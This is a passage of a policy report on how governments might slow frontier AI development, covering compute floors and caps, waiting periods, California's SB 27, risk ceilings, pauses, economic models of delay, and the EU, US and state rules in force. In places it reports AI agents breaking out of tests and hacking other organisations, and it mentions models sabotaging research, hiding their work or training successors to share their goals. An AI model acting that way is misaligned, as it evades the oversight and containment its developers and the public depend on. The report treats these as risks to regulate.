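| None | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100% |
| 25% safety floor only | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 70% customer floor only | 25 | 5 | 70 | 71% |
| Both floors | 5 | 25 | 70 | 32% |

A safety floor alone might not slow capability research, because the company can take the extra compute from what it uses to serve customers. The customer floor prevents this. With both floors, capability research loses nine tenths of its compute but only about two thirds of its speed.

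The floors also weaken as the company grows, because they limit shares of compute, not amounts. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5% of the total will equal the original 50 units after about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the capabilities of the most advanced models, including those a company uses only internally, and adjust the floors in response. But floors that already add up to 95% can't be raised much. To keep research slow, a government would need another rule within two years, or a limit on total compute.

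The easiest way for a company to meet its safety floor may be to count capability research towards it, since much safety research also makes models more useful, for example by making them follow instructions more reliably. Under Lifland and colleagues' proposal, auditors would check that the company publishes all the code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, and wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research. A company that counted valuable capability research as safety work would then be giving the results to its competitors. This is clever, but it depends on the exceptions staying narrow, and some safety work, such as research on how to defeat a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish.

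A company could also misuse the customer share, for example by selling access to a friendly start-up that used the models for AI research and passed the results back. To detect this, auditors would have to find out who the customers were and what they did with the models, which is much harder than counting the chips that served them.

A cap on research compute limits capability research directly and lets the company divide the rest of its compute as it likes. If the cap is set at 5%, however, a company must own 20 chips for every one it uses for research, so it can speed up research by buying more chips and finding customers for them. As a side effect, a percentage cap favours companies with large customer businesses over those that mainly do research, and it encourages companies to build data centres.

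### Making new models wait

A waiting period restricts what companies may do with their newest models, without limiting compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Requiring each model to wait before it helps build a successor is aimed specifically at recursive self-improvement. With a nine-month wait, a chain of models, each built with the help of the one before, can grow by at most one model every nine months, however fast research becomes. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six models a year. While models improve slowly, the wait has little effect, because the approved model is nearly as good as the newest. If models began to improve very quickly, the approved model would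 fall far behind and the rule would slow development more. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, which Lifland and colleagues count as an advantage.

An inspector has to know which model the researchers are using. The inspector could check access logs, and a company could block new models from its research systems. Checking which model researchers use seems easier than checking what every chip is used for, though an engineer might still copy a useful answer from the customer version of a new model.

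Companies could easily comply with a short wait, because they already spend time testing new models and the wait could overlap with the tests. Amodei's version applies to a "much stronger" model, so a developer might also avoid the wait by releasing several modest upgrades, none much stronger than the last. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

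### What SB 27 would require

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with Bonta's backing. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe the bill's terms in detail and give the fullest account of its weaknesses, although they support it and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

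The cap would limit the percentage of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The waiting period would begin when the developer last changed a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so further training would restart it. Until the period ended, the developer could train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use its output, such as the answer the engineer copied, to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

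Both limits would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves blank the percentage for the cap and the length of the wait. Whether the law slows anything depends on those two numbers. A cap of 50% would not affect Gan's baseline developer, while a cap of 5% would cut its research compute by nine tenths. From July 2027 the California Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the wait every quarter.

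The rules would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A good AI chip of the early 2020s performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 in about a month. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

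The main loophole is that the cap and the wait cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. Methods improve so quickly that Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained just below this threshold can probably beat the larger but older models that a developer could use after waiting several months. A developer could then automate its research with a series of small new models and never wait. The same exemption might let it avoid the cap, and even the $1 billion test, which counts only spending on models above the threshold. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Developers might also hand research to start-ups, which could use the newest models without waiting.

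Counting compute is another problem, because the bill measures it in operations and lets each developer choose the method. Many chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research in 16-bit arithmetic and half to serve customers in 8-bit. Counting operations would put research at about a third of the total, although it uses half the chips.

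Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and how they divide their compute, along with surveys of how much AI helps their staff. Independent verification would become compulsory only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap began, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. For violations, the attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million a day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever was greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might accept paying $1 million a day to stay ahead.

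As of 9 December 2026, the bill was only a proposal. Legislators were due to begin work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. That left less than three months to pass the bill before the intended start. Congress could also override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced that draft either. Amodei opposes such broad preemption and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

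Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed SB 27 and AB 1. Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher, liked AB 1 but worried about capping compute by percentage. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, though a year earlier he would not have backed such a bill, for fear that a government would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Lifland and colleagues fear instead that the limits will be too weak and come too late. One of them put the median date for a superhuman AI researcher at May 2027, only a month after the cap would begin.

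### Limiting the danger itself

Rules on compute shares and waiting periods limit the chance of catastrophe only indirectly. Lifland and colleagues consider it ideal to limit that chance directly, for instance by requiring each company to keep the risk it imposes of human extinction or a similar disaster below 1% per month. Outside assessors would judge the risk. In Gan's version, a developer that reaches the limit slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed compute to safety research.

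Unlike a compute cap, a risk ceiling rewards companies for becoming safer. A developer might switch to a method that needs ten times as much compute but is easier to control, because the lower risk would let it advance further before reaching the ceiling. It could also go faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. The ceiling restricts building models as well as releasing them, because a model can do harm even before release.

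A limit of 1% a month is less strict than it sounds, because the risk accumulates. A company that stayed exactly at the limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three such companies would together have about a 30% chance. A legislature that understood this might well choose a lower limit.

The greater difficulty is that nobody can measure the hazard. Assessors can examine a model's capabilities, its behaviour and the company's safeguards, but turning these into a monthly probability takes judgment, and two honest assessors might differ by a factor of ten. A company that wanted to comply without slowing down would look for an optimistic assessor, so the government would have to choose the assessors or at least stop companies from choosing their own. Lifland and colleagues admit that this subjectivity makes a ceiling more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious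 government than simpler rules are. They would start with the simpler rules and move to a ceiling after more preparation.

### Pauses and bans

Their simplest option is a temporary pause, which would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Inspectors would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, because both would be illegal. The main drawback is that safety research would stop too.

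A pause that moved research compute to safety would make better use of the time, but it would bring back the relabelling problem. Lifland and colleagues would end the pause once the government could enforce floors or a waiting period, and they might skip the pause if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

A company can obey a pause while preparing for its end by planning experiments and continuing to buy chips. In Gan's model, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that was using half its compute before a year-long pause can match its old pace afterwards with an eighth. If it returns to using half, it goes faster than before. A pause is therefore likely to delay development by less than its own length, unless a limit on research follows it.

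California lawmakers have proposed something close to this option. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that their December package included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. The moratorium is in a separate bill, SB 11, and would be stricter than SB 27, which lets research on self-improvement continue at a limited rate.

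A permanent ban is the strictest rule. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban might not slow anyone until a developer came close to the forbidden level. Inspectors would then have to recognise a system more capable than any they had seen, ideally before the developer finished building it.

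A ban on training runs above a compute threshold is relatively easy to check, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. It applies as soon as a planned run exceeds the threshold, whether or not anyone can predict what the model will do. Companies would respond by training just below the threshold and looking for better methods, so a fixed threshold would allow stronger models every year. A capability threshold would avoid this problem, but a developer could appear to stay under it by testing its model badly.

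### Can a law define recursive self-improvement?

SB 11 and Amodei's speed limit both depend on identifying recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says no system can do this yet. A law using this definition would forbid nothing until AI could do that work without any human involvement. It would not cover the current work of Anthropic's engineers, who already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025, because people are still in charge. But a law against any use of AI in AI research would ban the coding assistants that nearly every engineer uses.

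It is hard to draw a line between AI assistance and self-improvement because a company may automate each step of AI research to a different degree, from choosing ideas and designing experiments to running them and interpreting the results. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. It is not obvious whether a law should treat such a project as assistance, self-improvement, or the safety research that a slowdown is supposed to encourage.

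A law can slow the automation of AI research without defining it. SB 27's cap counts all compute used for frontier research, whether a person or an AI directs the work, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a human nominally in charge. The bill's waiting period does need some definition, because it forbids a company to use a new model to "automate" research. Lifland and colleagues think the bill's wording is good but may be too vague to enforce. It would help if the law gave examples of what the rule covers, such as an agent that runs thousands of training experiments overnight, and what it doesn't, such as an employee asking a chatbot to correct an email. Courts already apply standards that have no exact boundary, such as "reasonable care."

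Another reply is to measure how far automation has gone, and let the law respond to the degree. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures. They consider some of the most useful ones fairly easy to collect:

- How a company divides its compute between research activities. A shift towards running its own models internally would suggest that AI is doing more of the research.
- The share of research spending that goes to compute. If a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff, the share is 80%, and it rises to 89% if AI replaces half of the staff costs.
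- A list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a large training run.
- Surveys of how far staff rely on AI, both for everyday work and for important decisions.

Other measures take more effort but are more informative about danger. A company could count the incidents in which an AI tried to sabotage research or hide what it had done. It could also recheck AI-generated work to count the errors its reviewers missed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

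None of these numbers is proof by itself. The compute share also rises when chips become more expensive, and employees may misjudge how much AI helps them. The authors therefore recommend reading several measures together. If AI were making more of the important decisions while its error rate was rising, a regulator would have good reason to look more closely.

These measures seem good enough to tell a regulator when to investigate or tighten a limit. They are less suitable as a legal boundary backed by large fines, because a company could change its accounts or survey questions to avoid crossing it. SB 27 uses them in the first way, by requiring developers to report their compute allocation and staff surveys. But the Office of Emergency Services would set limits from July 2027, more than a year before anyone had to verify the figures.

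## How much delay is worth its cost?

A delay prolongs people's exposure to the dangerous models that already exist and makes them wait for any medicine and income that better models would bring. The right length of delay depends on how fast researchers learn and what people lose by waiting. Nobody has measured how fast researchers learn, and people disagree about how to count the losses.

### Why going slower can add danger

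A model in use can do harm on any day it runs, so the danger from using it, called state hazard, grows with time. Building a stronger model adds step hazard, the danger that comes from not yet knowing how the new model will behave. Step hazard depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes.

Suppose capability has to rise by ten steps. Each step adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, H, and the models in use add 0.02 a month. At one step a month, H reaches 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H), is 39%. At half that speed, the steps still add 0.3 but twenty months of use add 0.4, so H reaches 0.7 and the chance rises to 50%. If researchers learn enough in the extra time to halve every hazard, H falls to 0.35 and the chance to 30%.

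A monthly hazard is close to the monthly probability of catastrophe only when it is small. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan describes a full-speed race in which the hazard climbs from 0.005 a month, a chance of about 0.5%, to 1.2 a month. A month at 1.2 would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

Gan also calculates the effect of slower development if nobody learned anything from safety research. Compute floors that stretch development from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A waiting period that added the same 12 months would raise it by 17 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. A one-year pause at the very start would lower the chance by about 5 points, because early models are fairly harmless and the company would return with four times the compute and move faster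 through the dangerous levels. This benefit could disappear if hurried steps are disproportionately risky, as people who worry about a build-up of unused compute expect.

### Two promises and an unknown

In Gan's scenario, a government promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each company. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because Lifland and colleagues guess that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the companies have 30 months to finish.

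Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

In the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, so halving the hazard takes about eight months. Research has diminishing returns, so putting all compute into safety makes learning only 2.74 times as fast and shortens the halving time to 2.9 months. The 5.8 halvings then take about 17 months, which is within the 30 months.

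If research were half as productive as assumed, gaining the same knowledge would take 34 months, and no rule could meet both promises. Productivity would have to be at least 57% of the assumed figure (17.2/30). The real minimum is higher, because 57% is enough only if a company spends all its compute on safety, and that company would never build the final model.

If research is less productive than assumed, models under compute floors arrive on the same dates but are more dangerous. With a ceiling, the danger stays capped but the delay grows, in the scenario to 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that fears a foreign rival may therefore prefer floors, although they do not guarantee any level of safety.

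### Learning first and building later

Gan proposes "learn-then-replay" as a way to keep both promises. For the first 12 months, a company puts all its compute into safety research and builds nothing stronger. It then follows its original path exactly one year late. Its compute has grown by then, so this takes only an eighth of it, and the other seven eighths stay on safety research.

The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed baseline. At the assumed productivity, the chance is 2%.

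Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they would get no services for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because services become much more valuable later, as models improve and compute grows. A company without customers for that long would also have no revenue to pay for new chips, yet the plan relies on its compute continuing to double every six months. Governments or very patient investors would have to pay for the chips.

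With better evidence about safety research, customers would lose less service under the plan. If regulators could be sure that the research was as productive as assumed, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and then give 39% of its compute to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of services over five years, but the chance of catastrophe would be 8% instead of 2%.

The best time to pause depends on how much stronger models help safety research. In the baseline, a one-year pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. But if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause is after about nine months. This gives some support to Amodei's view that researchers need capable models to study. In the baseline, pausing after about month 16 adds risk,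 because the models in use are already so dangerous that the risk of running them for another month outweighs the benefit of what researchers learn.

Like the scenario's other main inputs, the research productivity figure of 8.3% a month is based on a judgment by Lifland and colleagues, who guessed that strict outside assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a one-year pause and worked backwards to the monthly figure, which is therefore derived from a guess about outcomes rather than a measurement of research.

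Gan also assumed that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, that early knowledge fully protects later models, and that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, learn-then-replay works even if research is only 59% as productive as assumed, but customers lose 43% of services over five years.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

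A regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can learn by waiting or by letting people use a little of it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that may know more than the regulator but cares less about harm to others. They prove that the best guarantee comes from a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. At each date, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself.

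Suppose a firm can run a technology at a scale of 1 or 10 for two years and can never scale it back. Each unit of scale gives society a benefit of 1 a year if the technology is safe and a loss of 2 a year if it is dangerous. There is a 60% chance that it is safe, and a year's trial at scale 1 would show whether it is.

| Policy | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
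| Scale 10 at once | +20 | −40 | −4 |
| Scale 1 for both years | +2 | −4 | −0.4 |
| No use at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale 1 in the first year, then 10 only if safe | +11 | −4 | +5 |

The last row is an adaptive speed limit. It prevents a firm that keeps all the gains but bears only an eighth of the harm from starting at scale 10, as it would prefer. If the firm's engineers secretly discovered before the start that the technology was dangerous, the firm would lose money by using it and would stay at zero. Society's average result would then be 6.6 instead of 5. If they discovered that the technology was safe, the firm would still have to obey the limit in the first year, so its secret knowledge could not lower the result below 5.

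A tax could also stop this firm from rushing, but the regulator would need to know the firm's motives. In the example, a first-year tax of 0.5 per unit is enough if the firm bears an eighth of the harm, but not if it bears almost none. The cap works in both cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of all the policies with this guarantee, their limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

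This is a strong argument for a limit that can change, but it doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. The regulator must still judge the odds and harms, and be able to enforce the cap. SB 27's quarterly reviews have a similar purpose, though the bill would cap shares of compute rather than the scale of the technology. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because stronger models had done little harm and taught people a great deal. They published that judgment in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

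### What delay does to incomes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that the more a technology promises, the more slowly people should sometimes adopt it. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors won't be able to switch back. The longer no disaster happens, the less likely one becomes, so it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

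Suppose a sector produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.5 with the new one, so switching gains 0.5. After a disaster, a sector that couldn't switch back would lose its old output and also suffer a net loss of 0.75 a year. If the old technology improves by 1% a year, the new one by 3%, and people discount the future at 5%, the old output is worth 1/0.04 = 25 today and the net losses come to 0.75/0.02 = 37.5, for a total of 62.5. Switching is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of being stuck in a disaster is below 0.5/62.5, or 0.8%. If the new technology improves by 4% instead, the net losses double to 75 and the acceptable chance falls to 0.5%.

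Faster growth makes the technology more damaging when it goes wrong. It also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future. Faster growth therefore favours slower adoption, but only if the damage would exceed the technology's benefits, and even then it can favour quicker adoption in the first years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely people use the technology. If the harms show up only in use, society learns less by waiting.

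Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a risk that waiting does not reduce. In the model, using AI makes incomes grow by about 10% a year but, as Stanford GSB explains, carries a 1% chance each year of ending the world. With logarithmic utility, a common way of representing how people value income, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years. According to Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, consumption would then be 55 times as high, with a one-in-three chance of extinction.

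The 40-year figure comes from comparing the gains from growth with what people stand to lose. With logarithmic utility, 10% growth adds 0.1 to well-being every year, however rich people already are. If a year of life is initially worth 6 on the same scale, a 1% risk of losing it lowers expected well-being by 0.06, so AI is worth using. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer. After 40 years it is worth 10, and people should stop using AI because the expected loss has risen to 0.1, which equals the gain from growth.

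The answer changes sharply if extra income matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is income relative to today's. It starts at 6 again, but no amount of income can raise it above 7. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk is about 4%, and even infinite wealth would not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Jones finds the same change at this level of risk aversion.

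If AI brought 10% growth instead of 2%, a one-year delay would leave incomes nearly 8% lower in every later year for as long as that growth lasted. This loss is large, but people could recover from it. Medical progress strengthens the case for speed, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does. In SIEPR's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, Jones says that if AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4% to 25% or more.

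### What delay does to lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, many of the people who died during a delay would have survived without it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have risky surgery. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. On these assumptions, launching it at once raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

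Waiting is often better still, because safety work lowers the risk. The table gives the best delay for existing people in Bostrom's simplest timing model.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
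| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best time to launch advanced AI is latest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is slow, waiting isn't worthwhile unless the risk is very high, and if progress is fast, further waiting soon becomes unnecessary. People who care less about the distant future should be more cautious, since they give less weight to the centuries of life that AI could add. If they discount the future by 3% a year and the risk stays at 50%, they should never launch. The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait.

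These results depend heavily on how many people die during the delay. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people are far from old age. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three.

Bostrom also leaves out future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the calculation in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that the calculation covered one component of a more plausible view and was not the position he would endorse overall. If humanity's survival matters most, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021)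 weighs AI risk against such dangers and still finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational.

On all these views, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the delay reduces its value. The table applies this rule to an AI risk that starts at 20%.

| What waiting costs | Best delay if AI risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if AI risk falls 50% a year |
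|---|---|---|
| Existing people die at 2.5% a year, as in Bostrom's model | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Existing people die at 0.75% a year, as now | About 11 years | 4.4 years |
| Only extinction counts, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | About 29 years | 7 years |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged during the delay. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration. Still, among people who agree on every technical question, some may want a delay of less than a year and others a delay of decades. They disagree much less if safety work quickly reduces the risk.

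The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom often finds it best to develop AI quickly and then pause before launching it, because researchers learn most from the finished system. In one scenario, with a 50% risk at the start and five years of development, the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to complete the period of fast safety progress. But Bostrom's main scenarios assume that a finished system does no harm until somebody launches it. In Gan's baseline, the models are already running, so a late pause adds danger. Judging by the Hugging Face break-in, developing AI quickly and pausing just before launch would need much better containment than OpenAI had in July 2026.

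## What have the laws and pledges in force slowed so far?

By December 2026, several laws and a White House pledge covered the companies that train the most capable models, but none limited how fast a company could make its models more capable. They mostly require companies to assess dangers, write down their precautions and report accidents. The measurable delays caused by such rules have been to product releases, and the clearest delay to research is one that a company chose.

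| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Heaviest sanction | What it can delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Anyone offering such a model in the EU | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and removal from the EU market | Release in the EU (lawyers dispute whether it reaches internal use) |
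| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, mainly those with sales above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Release, if it would break the company's own published rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As in California |
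| US Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | Companies that volunteer | None | Release, by up to 30 days |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service | Release in China |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026, first deadlines on 31 December | Six companies that signed voluntarily | None | Nothing directly |

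### Europe's rules and their first test

The AI Act is strictest about models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A company can show compliance by following a code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if its systemic risk is acceptable. That promise could in principle stop a training run, but each company decides what counts as acceptable.

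The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, after agents from both companies had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the investigations do open then, more than four months will have passed since OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, and OpenAI has since released a new frontier model.

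The Act may not cover the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both sides can cite the Act's preamble, which excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

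Whether the Commission can legally police what companies do with a model before release matters more for slowing AI than the size of any fine. That power would let it regulate the work that makes the next model stronger. Without it, the Act affects little more than what Europeans can buy.

The fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to wait. A company worth $1 trillion with yearly sales of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. In Gan's baseline, a racing company that waits one month loses 2.75% of what it stands to gain. For this company, that would be about $27 billion if its market value reflects that gain, so the maximum fine would be no more than it would lose by waiting two days. Losing access to the European market would hurt far more, but the Commission has not yet used its power to impose that on a frontier model.

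### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This gives officials some view of internal use, but the law does not make companies wait for approval.

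The law could still delay a release, because a company that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework promised for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute shows that this kind of law gives companies a reason to promise less, because it is easier to catch a company breaking strict, precise promises than vague ones.

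The $1 million fine is also small. A company that just meets the law's $500 million sales threshold takes in that much in less than a day, and the largest developers do so in minutes or hours.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee the companies. It takes effect in January 2027, so it cannot have caused much delay yet, except through companies preparing for it.

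### Voluntary review in Washington

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes federal policy as voluntary and innovation-first, while states such as New York and California pass laws on frontier models. Federal policy was less voluntary after October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump was able to revoke that order on his first day back in office in January 2025 because Congress had not itself required the reports.

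Trump's order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), dates from 2 June 2026. It begins by attributing American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under the review described in Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, use classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. The government then invites the developer to provide access for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

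An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over fears that the order would harm American competitiveness, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. This is a small, well-documented case of competitive pressure shortening a delay before it took effect.

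Even a 30-day government review need not slow a company down. Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed within days to take part. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the review in their release schedules, but a company that already spends a month on its own tests can give the government access at the start of that month and still release the model on the planned date. Its researchers can use the model the whole time.

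Outsiders cannot check how long the reviews have taken. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the detailed framework was ready, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. Advocacy groups were still asking Trump to publish it five weeks later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

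Voluntary testing also happens only if the company agrees to it. In September, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The institute did test an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. A committee of independent board members should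 receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

The Accord creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, because the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date, according to the White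 House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company could meet all of these deadlines without delaying any model. It has to hire an auditor by December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The statement also describes the standards as internal, and the Accord doesn't require a company to hold back a model that an auditor criticises. As Gan's model predicts, audits without a limit on speed don't slow the race.

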